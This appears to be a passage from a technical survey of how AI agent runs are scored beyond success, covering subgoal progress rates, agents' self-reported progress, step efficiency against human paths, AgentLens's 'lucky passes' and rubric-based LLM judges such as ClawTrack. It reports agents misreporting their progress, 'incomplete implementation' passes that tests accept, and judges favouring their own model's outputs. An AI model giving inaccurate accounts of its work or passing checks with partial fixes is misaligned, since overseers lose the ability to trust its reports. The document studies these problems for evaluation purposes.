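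Whether progress is measured in steps or time also matters. Li and colleagues found that the model Hunyuan hy4 needed a median of 58 steps to solve a task, fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 68, but took 141 seconds per step. It ranked fourth after three hours but would have ranked ninth after one hour.

The judge in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* agreed fairly well with a human rater, with kappa between 0.60 and 0.94 across eight comparisons, but each comparison covered only 27–42 notes from 9 or 10 runs. The study also counted notes that the human found ambiguous as agreements, which may have raised the figures. As the paper acknowledges, a judge that reads only the trajectory can also miss failures that don't appear there. For example, if the exchange tool returned "done" without changing the shop's database, the judge would credit an exchange that never happened.

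### Where subgoal counts mislead

Giving every subgoal equal weight counts minor preparation as much as major achievements. One *AgentBoard* task is to freeze orange juice, and its five subgoals are entering the kitchen, opening the freezer, opening the fridge, taking a temperature reading and obtaining solid juice. An agent that only enters the kitchen and opens the freezer and fridge already has a progress rate of 60%. The original scoring of these science tasks had the opposite fault. It gave as little as one point out of 100 for some necessary early steps, so an agent could do useful work and still score close to zero.

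Elapsed time is no better a guide to how much weight each step should get. *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress* (2026) criticizes an earlier robotics measure in which progress rose evenly with time, because the time a step takes may not reflect how much it contributes. The paper instead uses the proportion of steps completed, which again treats all steps as equal. An evaluator also can't safely treat every state that successful runs pass through as a subgoal. *MileGPO* (2026), a paper on a method for training agents, found that such states are not always reliable signs of progress.

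Nobody has shown that one set of weights is right, and the choice affects the score. If filing the exchange counted for 0.7 and each of the other subgoals for 0.1, the jacket run that stopped at the stock check would score 0.2 instead of 0.5. To test whether the choice also changes the conclusion, an evaluator can recompute a ranking under several reasonable weightings and report any changes. Without a good argument for particular weights, equal ones at least make the score easy to interpret.

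Taking the maximum creates a different problem, because an agent keeps credit for work it later undoes. If the agent filed the jacket exchange at step 8 and cancelled it by mistake at step 9, the progress rate would stay at 1.0 even though the run would fail the outcome check. The formula in *AgentBoard* uses the best single state, whereas *SkillGen* (2025) is more lenient and credits every subgoal achieved at any step. Suppose a task requires two doors to be open, and the agent opens the first, closes it, and then opens the second. *AgentBoard*'s formula gives 0.5 and *SkillGen*'s gives 1.0, although the doors were never open together.

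Gan and colleagues solve this by recording both current progress, the share of subgoals that hold now, and attained progress, the highest that share has been so far. After the mistaken cancellation, current progress would be 0.75 and attained progress 1.0, and a reviewer would see from the difference that work had been lost. A temporary fall can be harmless, for example when an agent cancels a wrong exchange to file the right one.

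In their audit, attained progress averaged 56.2% among 40 failed GPT-5.5 runs that used up their 25 actions. Eight runs reached at least 80%, but none reached 100%, so no agent had completed the task and then undone it. The sample covers only one model on one set of websites, and longer tasks offer more chances to overwrite good work. Li and colleagues check for such losses by running their grader every 30 minutes.

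A fixed list of subgoals also assumes a single way to reach the goal. *AgentBoard* allows detours, but each task must have only one valid set of subgoals. *AgentBoard* rewrote 36 of the 90 science tasks to ensure this, for example changing "vaporize liquid" to "vaporize liquid with a stove" because a blast furnace would also have worked. Under 5% of the whole benchmark was edited. Rewriting tasks is reasonable in a test, but an evaluator who grades real sessions has to accept whichever route the agent and the user chose.

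Evaluators also have to decide whether order matters. *AgentRewind* (2026) scores 82 engineering tasks against an ordered checklist and counts how many items the final state meets before the first one it misses. If an agent skips the identity check but completes the other three jacket subgoals, a plain count gives 0.75, while an ordered count gives 0 if the identity check is first on the list. The ordered count suits tasks where later work is worthless or unacceptable without the earlier work, but it is too harsh when order doesn't matter, such as booking a hotel and a flight for a trip. *OSWorld 2.0* compares the final state with all of a task's checkpoints, about 27 on average, in no fixed order so that different valid routes can earn credit. Unordered scoring seems the better default, with a separate rule for any step that must come first.

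Finally, easy early subgoals inflate average progress. *AgentBoard* measures progress on its online shopping tasks as the mean of scores for three pages: the search results, the product and the order confirmation. The results page gets the score of the best product listed on it, so an agent earns credit for a sensible search before it has chosen anything. Llama2-13b had a progress rate of 63.5% on these tasks and a success rate of 10.8%. GPT-4 succeeded 3.6 times as often, but its progress rate was only 13 points higher. The shopping tasks also raise Llama2-13b's mean progress across all tasks from 13.3% to 18.9%.

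Gan and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-5.5's reports of its own progress. On average, the first action added 23.6 percentage points, the second added 19.0, and the sixth added 4.2. Early actions often open the right page, which most agents can do.

Reporting how many runs reach each subgoal shows where runs fail, which an average can hide. Imagine 100 attempts at the jacket exchange in which 95 agents verify the customer, 90 find the order, 50 check the stock and 20 file the exchange. Mean progress is 64%, even though only one customer in five gets the exchange filed. The counts show that the largest loss comes between finding the order and checking the stock.

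### Estimating progress without subgoals

An open-ended request may not have subgoals written in advance. An evaluator could instead ask a model after each step what percentage of the task is complete. The simplest choice is to ask the agent itself, but agents are often wrong about how much they have completed.

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested a coarser kind of self-report. They had customer service agents end each message with a label for the current stage: gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or complete. They compared the labels with the state of the test environment, counting either of the first two as correct if the agent had not yet changed anything. On telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right in over 90% of cases before acting and about 88% after completion, but in only 5.8–11.5% of cases in between. Most of the mid-task errors named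 a stage that the agent had already passed. After the researchers removed some formatting that their script could not read, GPT-6 Astra's labels were right every time in the middle of a task but only 48.1% of the time after completion.

Asking an agent to estimate its progress during a run can also change how it performs. In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had agents assess their progress before each action on 256 shopping tasks. The success rate fell from 57.4% to 53.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 42.8% to 36.3% for GPT-5.1. To avoid affecting the agent, evaluators should collect the estimates from the finished log.

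The same paper introduces RePro, a training method in which the agent reviews its finished run and gives each step a new progress percentage. Since the shopping tasks have no correct value for progress midway, the researchers examined patterns in the estimates. They measured the average gap between the estimates for successful and failed runs at the same step. They also calculated monotonicity, which is the share of changes in the estimate that were not decreases. They counted a run as having a plateau if at least half of its changes were smaller than one point, and as having a decline if the estimate dropped by more than 10 points in any single change.

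| Estimates | Gap between successes and failures | Monotonicity in failed runs | Failed runs with a plateau | Failed runs with a decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model, while acting | 1.9 points | 100% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 7B model, while acting | 0.0 points | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| 3B model, RePro | 31.6 points | 92.8% | 12.8% | 30.6% |
| 7B model, RePro | 19.3 points | 95.7% | 6.5% | 20.1% |

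The first two rows show why monotonicity is a poor test by itself. A good estimate should sometimes fall during a failed run, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model's estimates rose almost in a straight line whether the run succeeded or failed, so they mostly tracked the number of steps taken. The 7-billion-parameter model's estimates hardly changed. Both patterns are almost perfectly monotonic, but neither contains much information about progress.

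RePro's estimates separate successes from failures, but comparing them with the other estimates is unfair. RePro is told whether the run succeeded before it makes its estimates, and it is instructed to put the last step of a successful run near 100. The other estimates come from agents that don't yet know the result. Some of RePro's gap between successes and failures therefore comes from its instructions and its knowledge of the outcome, so the gap can't show whether a signal available during a run predicts success. Knowing the outcome also doesn't prevent misunderstandings. In one failed run, the agent mistook a Henley T-shirt for the dress shirt the user wanted, and RePro put its progress at 100%.

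Robotics researchers can test such estimates more directly, because they often have a demonstration of the whole task. *ProgressLM* (2026) takes an image from partway through a task and assigns it a percentage according to its place in the demonstration. If the image and the demonstration don't match, the correct answer is "N/A", which tests whether a model will decline to guess. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) uses demonstrations that include mistakes and recoveries. It measures average error as well as rank correlation, which alone would miss a constant overestimate.

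How estimated progress changes during a run can matter more than its highest value. In *Motus2* (2026), a robot had to put a phone in a box and close the lid. Estimated progress rose to 0.60 when the phone was inside, close to the 0.63–0.65 at which successful runs of several tasks ended. It fell to −0.26 only after the robot had repeatedly failed to close the lid. Scoring the run by its highest value would have made this failure look almost like a success.

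## Comparing a run with known good paths

The jacket run ended with a progress rate of 1.0, and it would have done so without its three wasted steps. To measure waste, an evaluator can compare the run with a good one. The simplest comparison is of length. Roitman defines trajectory efficiency as

efficiency = steps in the shortest successful run / steps taken

and gives failed runs a score of 0. The jacket run took ten steps and needed seven, so its efficiency is 0.7. Another simple measure is the share of tool calls that repeat an earlier call. The jacket run made seven tool calls, and two of them, the second order lookup and the second stock check, were repeats.

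### Counting steps

The shortest possible run is rarely known, so evaluators usually count a person's steps instead. An agent may take fewer steps than this reference, so *GeoAgentBench* (2026) caps the ratio of reference steps to agent steps at 1. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), a study of web agents, divides the agent's steps by the reference steps and averages this ratio over successful runs only. Including failures would have changed the averages, because three of the agents took nearly twice as many steps in failed runs as in successful ones.

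Agents tend to take more steps than people. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) provides the best human-made trajectory for each of the 369 tasks in the OSWorld benchmark, and leading agents took 1.4–2.7 times as many steps. In *UI-CUBE* (2025), agents took 1.5–3.3 times as many steps as people on simple tasks and 1.2–2.1 times as many on complex ones. Newer agents can still take many more steps than people. In *ComponentBench* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash with one browser scaffold passed 95.2% of tasks, but only 56.1% within the human step count. Even the lower figure overstates the agent's efficiency, because one step in this scaffold can bundle up to four actions.

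A shorter run isn't always a better one, though. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *RideWay*, asked people to compare pairs of successful runs by ride-hailing agents on the same task. The raters read the transcripts without seeing any counts and chose the more efficient run. The researchers fitted their choices with a score that starts at 1 and shrinks with every tool call or message beyond a human reference:

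score = 0.884^(excess tool calls) × 0.783^(excess messages)

If the human reference for the jacket exchange has four tool calls and as many messages as the run, the run has three excess calls and scores 0.884³, or 0.69.

On tasks not used to fit it, the score picked the run raters preferred in 90.6% of the 53 pairs with different numbers of excess messages. In the 22 pairs that differed only in tool calls, it was right half the time. Raters preferred the run with more calls as often as the run with fewer. Two raters agreed on 78.3% of such pairs, so they weren't choosing at random. Unlike a count of calls, they could apparently tell a useful check from a wasted one.

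*Eta Given Delta* (2026) proposes counting a tool call as useful if it raises the expected correctness of the final answer, which would give credit for useful checks. This is closer to what an evaluator wants to know, but a single log isn't enough to determine an expectation over many possible runs.

### Matching a person's steps

A person's run also shows which steps to expect. Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, recorded their own steps on 794 of the 812 tasks in the WebArena benchmark. For each task they calculate

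step success rate = human steps that the agent matched / all human steps

recovery rate = recoveries / deviations

repetitiveness rate = 1 − (steps that repeat the step just before / all steps)

and then average over tasks. A deviation is a step that doesn't fulfil the current human step, and a recovery is a return to one of the next few human steps. Despite its name, a high repetitiveness rate means little repetition.

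Suppose the human reference for the jacket exchange consists of the seven useful steps. The agent matched all seven, so its step success rate is 1. It deviated at steps 3, 5 and 9 and returned to the reference each time, so its recovery rate is also 1. Its repetitiveness rate is 0.9, because only the second order lookup repeats the step just before it. The late stock check doesn't count as a repeat, because the agent filed the exchange between the two checks.

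Shahnovsky and Dror compared two agents that both used the small model GPT-4o-mini. One chose each action as it went, and the other wrote a full plan first.

| | Step-by-step agent | Plan-first agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step success rate, all runs | 82% | 58% |
| Step success rate, successful runs | 89% | 63% |
| Recovery rate | 36% | 31% |
| Repetitiveness rate | 79% | 81% |
| Mean steps (human: 7.9) | 15.0 | 20.2 |

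Shahnovsky and Dror report overall success rates of 38% and 36%, which are close to the recovery rates, and infer that recovery tends to coincide with completing the task. This doesn't follow from similar averages, because the runs that recovered may not be the runs that succeeded. The overall success rates are also doubtful, since neither agent's reported success rate exceeds 13% on any of the five types of website.

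The second row of the table shows the problem with using a single reference path. Even when the plan-first agent succeeded, it matched only 63% of the human's steps, and many of the unmatched steps were apparently unnecessary or replaceable. Some may also have been wrongly marked as unmatched, since a language model did the matching and the paper reports no human check of it.

In one task, the agent must find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport. To start the second leg from Harvard, the human clicked "Reverse Directions", while the agent planned to type "Harvard University" into the "From" box. Both methods work, but the agent's plan also left out selecting the walking option, which could produce a wrong answer. Strict matching treats both differences as missed steps. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) also criticizes benchmarks that rely on one correct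 trajectory and so penalize valid alternatives.

### Allowing for several good routes

When an agent has only a few tools, an evaluator can list every valid route. For *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (2025), people identified which tools depend on the results of others, and an algorithm generated every route that respects those dependencies. In the jacket exchange, the agent could look up the order before or after checking stock, but would have to do both before filing the exchange. The test follows the agent through the tree of valid routes and stops at the first action that fits none of them.

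Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, compare what the agent found out instead of the calls it made. Three people independently solved each of 191 tasks, and the researchers merged their solutions into a graph of facts, intermediate results and required states. If the agent needs the total on a receipt, it can view the image or use text recognition, and either earns credit. Each tool call gets one of four labels:

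- **Effective:** it produced new evidence, or prepared for a call that did.
- **Redundant:** it worked but contributed nothing the graph recognizes.
- **Repeat:** it was identical to an earlier successful call.
- **Error:** it failed.

In the jacket run, 4 of the 7 calls (57%) would count as effective: the identity check, the first order lookup, the first stock check and the filing. The refund policy lookup would be redundant, and the other two calls would be repeats.

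These labels show large differences between agents with the same success rate. On 43 tasks that required working out a strategy, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro each solved 28. Astra averaged 26.2 calls per task, while Kimi averaged 62.4. In successful runs, 52% of Astra's calls were effective, compared with 34% of Kimi's.

The method still penalizes some careful work. An agent that rereads a receipt with a different tool earns no new credit, even if the first reading was blurry. If an agent looks up an order before and after filing an exchange, to confirm that the change went through, the second lookup counts as a repeat. Liu and colleagues list rereading after a change among the cases human reviewers should examine.

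### How AgentLens scores a run

Software tasks have too many solutions to list in advance, so Sahoo and colleagues build the reference for AgentLens from runs that passed. Eight models worked on tasks from SWE-bench Verified using the OpenHands scaffold. The researchers kept the 47 tasks with at least five passing runs. This left 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed and 679 failed.

First, a set of rules labels each action as exploration (E), implementation (I), verification (V) or orchestration (O), which covers planning and bookkeeping. Searching the code is exploration, editing it is implementation, and running tests is verification. Some labels depend on the agent's earlier actions. Reading a file is normally exploration, but it counts as verification if the agent has already edited that file.

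Next, the software merges five passing runs of the same task into one branching reference, known as a prefix tree acceptor. Runs that start the same way share a path, which splits where they diverge. Two actions can count as the same without being identical, for example if they read mostly the same lines of a file. The reference never includes the run being scored.

AgentLens then calculates four signals and combines them into a score from 0 to 100. In a hypothetical example, two runs have nine steps each, and the reference has 12 steps across all its branches.

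| Signal | What it measures | Weight | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | Overlap with the closest path, allowing for order | 0.20 | 40 | 40 |
| Set coverage | Share of all reference steps matched, in any order | 0.15 | 25 | 25 |
| Coherence | Forward movement without backtracking or blind retries | 0.30 | 80 | 56 |
| Temporal profile | Similar mix of labels early, midway and late | 0.35 | 75 | 40 |
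| Combined score | | | 62.0 | 42.6 |

Each run matches three of the 12 reference steps, so its coverage is 25%. The closest path has six steps, so each run matches half of it. A third of each run's own steps have a match. Structural alignment is the harmonic mean of 1/2 and 1/3, which is 0.40.

The formula for coherence is

coherence = forward moves / (forward moves + backtracks) × (1 − blind retries / all transitions)

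Run A goes E E E I V E I V V. It moves forward four times, for example from exploration to implementation, and backtracks once, from verification to exploration. With no blind retries, its coherence is 4/5, or 0.80. Run B goes E I V E I V E I V, with six forward moves and two backtracks. If its last two edits are blind retries, its coherence is 6/8 × (1 − 2/8), or about 0.56. The temporal profiles here are assumed.

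Run A shares little with the reference but still gets a fair score because it works in a sensible order. Roughly 53% of the passing runs were coherent but took an unusual route, and scoring them only on overlap would have marked them down.

The quality tiers use a second score. It gives 30% of the weight to whether the run went through the same stages as the reference, 25% to coverage of the closest path, 25% to coherence, and 10% to structural alignment. The last 10% is for the outcome, so every passing run gets those 10 points. This score leaves out the temporal profile, which has the largest weight in the first score. A passing run is Ideal at 70 or above, Solid from 47 up to 70, and Lucky below 47.

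### The lucky passes

Of the 1,136 passing runs, 229 (20.2%) were Ideal, 785 (69.1%) were Solid and 122 (10.7%) were Lucky. The software sorted the Lucky runs into five kinds.

| Kind | Runs | Share | Typical behaviour | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | 15.6% | Edits within eight steps and tests nothing | 34,000 |
| Brute force | 42 | 34.4% | Retries until something works | 857,000 |
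| Incomplete implementation | 41 | 33.6% | Makes a partial fix that the tests accept | 162,000 |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | 4.1% | Searches at length without focus | 1,377,000 |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | 12.3% | Takes a sound route missing from the reference | 233,000 |

A developer might care about extra steps even when the code works, because they use more tokens (a measure of how much text the model processes). In one case of excessive exploration, GPT-4.1 fixed a bug with a one-line change, ran the tests successfully and then continued for another 57 steps. The run used 2.62 million tokens.

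Lucky passes made up 0.5% of passing runs for Claude Opus 4.5 and 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Newer models have since replaced all eight models tested, so the rates describe an older generation of agents. Claude Opus 4.6 had the third-highest pass rate, 77.3%, but ranked sixth on process quality. It also produced 17 of the 19 minimal and unverified passes. GPT-4o had the lowest pass rate but ranked third on quality. The quality ranking was the same on the 22 tasks that all eight models solved at least once, which suggests that GPT-4o didn't rank third just because it solved only easy tasks.

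Two runs of the same task show how much this measure can differ from step counts. GPT-4o found the faulty line, fixed it, added a test and ran the relevant tests in 11 steps, and its run scored 88. Opus 4.6 made an edit and stopped after four steps without testing it. Its run scored 33, although a comparison by length alone would rate it much better than GPT-4o's.

Counting redundant steps would mislead in the same way. Redundant steps appeared in 57.2% of Ideal runs and 24.6% of Lucky runs, partly because Ideal runs were longer and more thorough. The tiers differed more clearly in how many steps they wasted on blind retries. Among runs with blind retries, Lucky runs wasted an average of 11.4 steps and Ideal runs wasted 2.7.

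### Does a lucky label mean poor work?

Sahoo and colleagues chose the four weights to best separate passes from failures in a pilot set of 278 runs. The combined score therefore partly measures how much a run resembles a typical pass. An agent that skips a check most passing runs include will lose points even if the check wasn't worth making.

The elaborate method also does worse at this separation than simply matching each run to its most similar passing run. Its AUC on the main set is 0.766, compared with 0.805 for the simple method. The simple method had an advantage because it compared each run with every available passing run instead of a merged set of five. Sahoo and colleagues argue that their reference is more informative because it shows where a run left the known routes. That is a reasonable argument for using it in debugging, but it isn't evidence that the quality verdicts are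 right.

The cutoff for Lucky has an even weaker basis. On the pilot set, a cutoff of 46.4 on the first score best separated passes from failures. The researchers rounded this up to 47 and applied it to the second score, which has different components and includes the 10 bonus points. The 10.7% share depends directly on this choice, but none of the robustness checks tried a different cutoff. Other choices mattered less. With references rebuilt from five random passing runs by other models, the share was 8.3%, and removing lucky runs from those references raised it to 9.2%.

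The 15 divergent but valid runs were counted as lucky passes, but they are sound solutions that differ from the reference. Leaving them out lowers the lucky share to 9.4%. In one, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug, fixed it and confirmed the fix, but overlapped with only 11.3% of the reference. Merging five runs reduces the problem of relying on a single reference but doesn't remove it.

Other cases cast doubt on the outcome check rather than the agent's process. One task accounts for 16 of the 122 lucky passes, and according to the paper, two of them, by GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-4.1, contain no edit to the source code. An agent can't fix a bug without changing anything, so either the tests passed without a fix, or the log or the recorded outcome is wrong. Calling such a run an "incomplete implementation" hides a problem that the benchmark's maintainers should look into.

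In the human study of action labels, the rules matched the raters' consensus 93.8% of the time, which is good evidence that the software can tell exploration from testing. The study doesn't show whether the quality verdicts are right, because the software assigned every tier and every kind of lucky pass automatically, and the paper reports no human ratings of either. Engineers who read a Lucky run and a Solid run of the same task might disagree about which was worse. For now, the tiers are better suited to choosing which passing runs a person should read than to lowering an agent's score.

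## Scoring the quality of steps with a rubric and a judge

A reference path can penalize sound work that nobody foresaw, as happened with the 15 divergent but valid runs that AgentLens labelled Lucky. A rubric describes good work in words, so it can cover routes that no one has listed or tried. A judge reads each step and picks the description that fits, so the score depends on how the judge interprets the rubric.

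### Writing the rubric

An evaluator first chooses the dimensions to grade. A single quality score is hard to act on because a step can be relevant but wasteful, or quick but based on a misreading. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several cognitive skills, has sensible rules for rubric items. Each item should be clear and measurable, test exactly one thing, and not depend on the others.

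The evaluator then writes anchors, which describe the behaviour that earns each mark. In Wu and colleagues' example, a finance task requires an agent to match sales records across three files. A step that reads all three files at once earns 0.8–1.0 for efficiency. Reading them one by one over three steps earns 0.4–0.6, and taking ten or more steps on a job that needs three or four earns at most 0.2. The anchors also vary with the stage of the work, so an agent doesn't lose marks for failing to check results it doesn't have yet.

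Anchors seem worth the effort. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges agreed well with people only when given both a description of each score and a reference answer. Averaging several sampled scores also worked better than taking the model's most likely score. The study graded single responses, but the advice probably applies to steps too.

The line between partial and full credit needs the most careful wording. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), three psychologists and a judge scored 100 agent runs against fixed rubrics, marking each item 0, 1 or 2. The judge matched the human mark on 91.8% of 1,080 items. The most common disagreement was a human mark of 1 and a judge mark of 2.

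An evaluator can also have a model rewrite the rubric. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) revises the rubric using runs with known outcomes to reduce false passes. This makes sense for a judge of whole-run success, but it would cause a problem for a process score, because a rubric tuned to predict the outcome can't provide independent evidence that good steps lead to success.

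### What the judge reads

A judge that reads the whole run can tell whether the agent later used the information it gathered. But it also sees how the run ended, and may mark down a reasonable step because of a bad outcome. Wu and colleagues therefore show the judge only the conversation up to the step it is marking. *MyPCBench* (2026) instead supplies every action and screenshot, which suits its purpose of checking what the agent achieved by the end.

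The evaluator also decides how many criteria the judge marks at once. *MyPCBench* runs the judge separately for each rubric item. Wu and colleagues ask for all the marks for a step in one response, which costs less but risks a halo effect, where one overall impression influences every mark. They warn the judge in the prompt that the dimensions rarely all deserve the same mark, but the marks still correlate at 0.49–0.67 across 13,641 trials. Some correlation is natural, since an agent on the right track tends to waste less effort, but the halo effect may account for part of it.

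### How ClawTrack scores a step

ClawTrack, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, has 320 tasks in eight fields, including finance, law and travel. They tested 21 models in over 16,000 trials, using simulated services such as calendars and shops. Human experts wrote rubrics for 40 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 worked out a general procedure from these and drafted the other rubrics from each task's instructions and reference solution. People then reviewed the drafts. The rubrics contain 12,541 items, about 39 per task.

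The same model acts as the judge. It gives each step four marks between 0 and 1:

- **Goal alignment (g):** does the step pursue the right subgoal?
- **Efficiency (e):** does it avoid redundant work?
- **Information use (i):** does it draw on the evidence available?
- **Result verification (v):** does the agent check results before relying on them?

The formulas are

step score = g × (0.4e + 0.4i + 0.2v)

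process score = mean of all step scores

Goal alignment is a multiplier because efficient work on the wrong subgoal is worth little. Verification has a lower weight because many steps produce nothing to verify. The verification score v defaults to 0.5 before the final step.

Here are some invented marks for two steps of the jacket run. Step 5 has two sets of marks, because the refund policy page might also contain the shop's exchange rules.

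| Step | g | e | i | v | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: Looks up the refund policy, which no longer matters | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 5: Looks up the refund policy, which covers exchanges too | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 7: Checks stock of the large | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.86 |

Step 7 scores 1.0 × (0.4 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.86. If the other six useful steps also score 0.86 and the two repeated lookups score 0.40, the process score is 0.69 under the harsh reading of step 5 and 0.75 under the generous one.

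A run passes only if its process score is at least 0.60 and its task score is at least 0.75. Completion counts for 80% of the task score and recovery from tool errors for 20%, but a severe safety violation reduces the task score to zero. The jacket run would pass under either reading.

Wu and colleagues also give a real example. Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a university experiment and work out the volume of a fish bag. It got the right answer in six steps, which scored 0.86, 0.63, 0.07, 0.74, 0.74 and 0.94. The 0.07 was for opening an irrelevant page. The process score was 0.66, and without that step it would have been 0.78. A second step like it would have lowered the score to 0.58, and the run would have failed despite its correct answer.

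### What the average misses

An agent can clear the process threshold without verifying anything, because each step scores 0.80 if v is 0 and the other three marks are perfect. The threshold is therefore much better at catching wasted effort than unchecked work, although unchecked work is closer to what most people would call luck. The paper's main example of a lucky pass is a run with a process score of 0.38, in which the agent made irrelevant searches from step 5 to step 12 before it found the answer. Those searches wasted time, but an agent that is slow to reach the right source isn't necessarily lucky.

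An average of step scores can also hide a missing step. If an agent files the jacket exchange without verifying the customer's identity, the judge has no identity check to score. The judge can lower the score for filing the exchange, but the average across steps may stay high. It is safer to test for essential procedures separately, as the grounded success rate does for prescribed tools.

An average also dilutes a serious mistake in a long run. In a 20-step run, one step with a score of 0 lowers the process score by at most 0.05. ClawTrack's safety rule covers the worst cases, and Wu and colleagues keep the individual step scores so that a reviewer can find the other mistakes. They tried weighting early steps less and final steps more, but this didn't separate successful runs from failures any better.

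The default mark for verification also makes it harder to interpret their claim that verification is the main weakness of current agents. They base this on the models' median marks for verification, which are only 0.4–0.7 and hardly change with task difficulty. But if many steps get 0.5 automatically, the average will stay near 0.5 even for an agent that carefully checks its final answer. Averaging v only over steps that produce something to check would be fairer.

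### The evidence for ClawTrack's scores

Three human experts graded 50 steps from 25 tasks, using the same rubrics as the judge. Across the 200 marks, the judge's scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.912, with a kappa of 0.851. Agreement was lowest for verification, where the correlation was 0.886. The sample is small, but this good result shows that the judge applies the rubrics much as people do. The experts weren't asked whether the rubrics reward the right behaviour.

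Wu and colleagues also had four models grade the same runs, and the scores had an average correlation of 0.81. They conclude that the scores depend on the rubrics and not on the judge's own preferences. However, judges can agree because they make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared judges with human ratings of essays, dialogues and other texts. On all seven sets of graded criteria, the judges agreed more with one another than with people. For essays by language learners, agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and human labels. The comparison with the three experts is therefore better evidence for ClawTrack than the agreement among models, even though it covers far fewer steps.

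Correlation also doesn't measure differences in strictness between judges, which matter when runs must reach a fixed threshold. On ClawTrack's 229 tasks without images or video, the models' average process scores range from 0.449 to 0.670, so many runs probably fall close to 0.60. A slightly stricter judge could fail many of them while ranking every run in the same order. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that strictness varied when they tested ten models on classifying answers as accurate or inaccurate. More detailed prompts reduced leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and changing the model shifted it by up to 56.1 points. An evaluator who changes the judge or rewrites the rubric should set the threshold again.

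#### A judge that also competes

Claude Opus 4.8 judges a ranking that includes itself. It has the highest process score on the 229 tasks, 0.670, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 0.660. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that judges tend to favour their own outputs and those of related models, even when a script can check every criterion. On a medical chat benchmark with more subjective criteria, this bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. Opus 4.8's lead of 0.010 is too small to rule out such an effect. But any such bias is not strong enough to put it first everywhere, since GPT-5.5 has the higher process score on the tasks with images, video or documents, 0.617 against 0.602.

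Hiding the models' names from the judges doesn't help much. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that telling judges which model wrote each answer reduced the bias only slightly, by about 8%. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it. A stricter design would exclude each judge's marks for models from its own family. Wu and colleagues already have grades from Gemini and GPT models, so they could publish a separate ranking for each judge.

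#### Could the judge infer the outcome?

The judge doesn't receive the final verdict, but it may be able to infer it, because its rubric comes from the reference solution and the judge reads the agent's answer at the last step. In the finance rubric, presenting clearly wrong totals as correct earns the lowest mark for verification, so the judge has to consider whether the answer is right.

A single step can noticeably change the process score of a short run. If the last step of the fish-bag run had scored 0 instead of 0.94, the process score would have fallen from 0.66 to 0.51. Because the last step contains the answer, some of the 0.466 correlation between process and task scores could come from scoring the answer itself. Recalculating the correlation without the last step would test this, but the paper doesn't report doing so.

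The double threshold is similarly weak evidence about luck. Wu and colleagues write that it filters "21.2% of lucky passes", which would literally mean that most lucky passes get through. They probably mean that 21.2% of the runs with a good enough task score had a process score below 0.60. Either way, the figure depends on the threshold, and nobody tested whether the rejected runs were less likely to succeed again.

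#### Training on high-scoring runs

If the process score measures something useful, runs with high scores should make better training examples. Wu and colleagues collected about 20,400 runs by three strong models on other benchmarks. From the runs with correct outcomes, they selected 5,000 at random and, separately, the 5,000 with the highest process scores. They then trained three Qwen3 models separately on each set.

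| Model | Task score, untrained | Task score, random runs | Task score, high-scoring runs | Tasks passed, random runs | Tasks passed, high-scoring runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.285 | 0.326 | 0.410 | 34 | 44 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.439 | 0.479 | 0.569 | 57 | 73 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.505 | 0.551 | 0.637 | 67 | 86 |

The last two columns show how many tasks each model passed at least once in three attempts. The paper doesn't give units for these figures, but they appear to be counts out of 229 tasks. If so, the gains are about 4–8 percentage points.

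The rise in passes is partly circular. A pass requires a good process score from the same judge that selected the training runs, so a model could pass more often by copying the style that judge prefers. The plain task score, which is more independent, rose by 0.084–0.090 when high-scoring runs replaced random ones in training, about twice what training on random runs had added. This is the best evidence in the paper that the process score contains useful information beyond the outcome.

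The gain may have other explanations. The high-scoring set may contain more runs by the strongest of the three models, or more tasks that resemble those in the test. WildClawBench, for example, supplied both training runs and some of ClawTrack's tasks. Matching the two training sets by model and benchmark would isolate the effect of step quality.

### Checking each step against earlier evidence

A judge that reads a long conversation can miss the point at which an agent makes something up. *Beyond the Final Answer* introduces TRACE, a method that gives the judge a more organized record called an evidence bank. After step t, the bank is

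Eₜ = {e₁, e₂, …, eₜ}, where each e = (tool, input, output)

The agent's own reasoning stays out of the bank, so a false claim can't later serve as evidence for itself. The judge uses the bank for three measures:

- **Hallucination:** the share of steps whose reasoning states something that the evidence from earlier steps doesn't support. Plans and reasonable inferences are allowed.
- **Efficiency:** the share of the evidence that was needed for the final answer. The judge decides this after the run, and the main results cover only runs with correct answers.
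- **Adaptivity:** whether the agent tries a sensible alternative after a tool fails.

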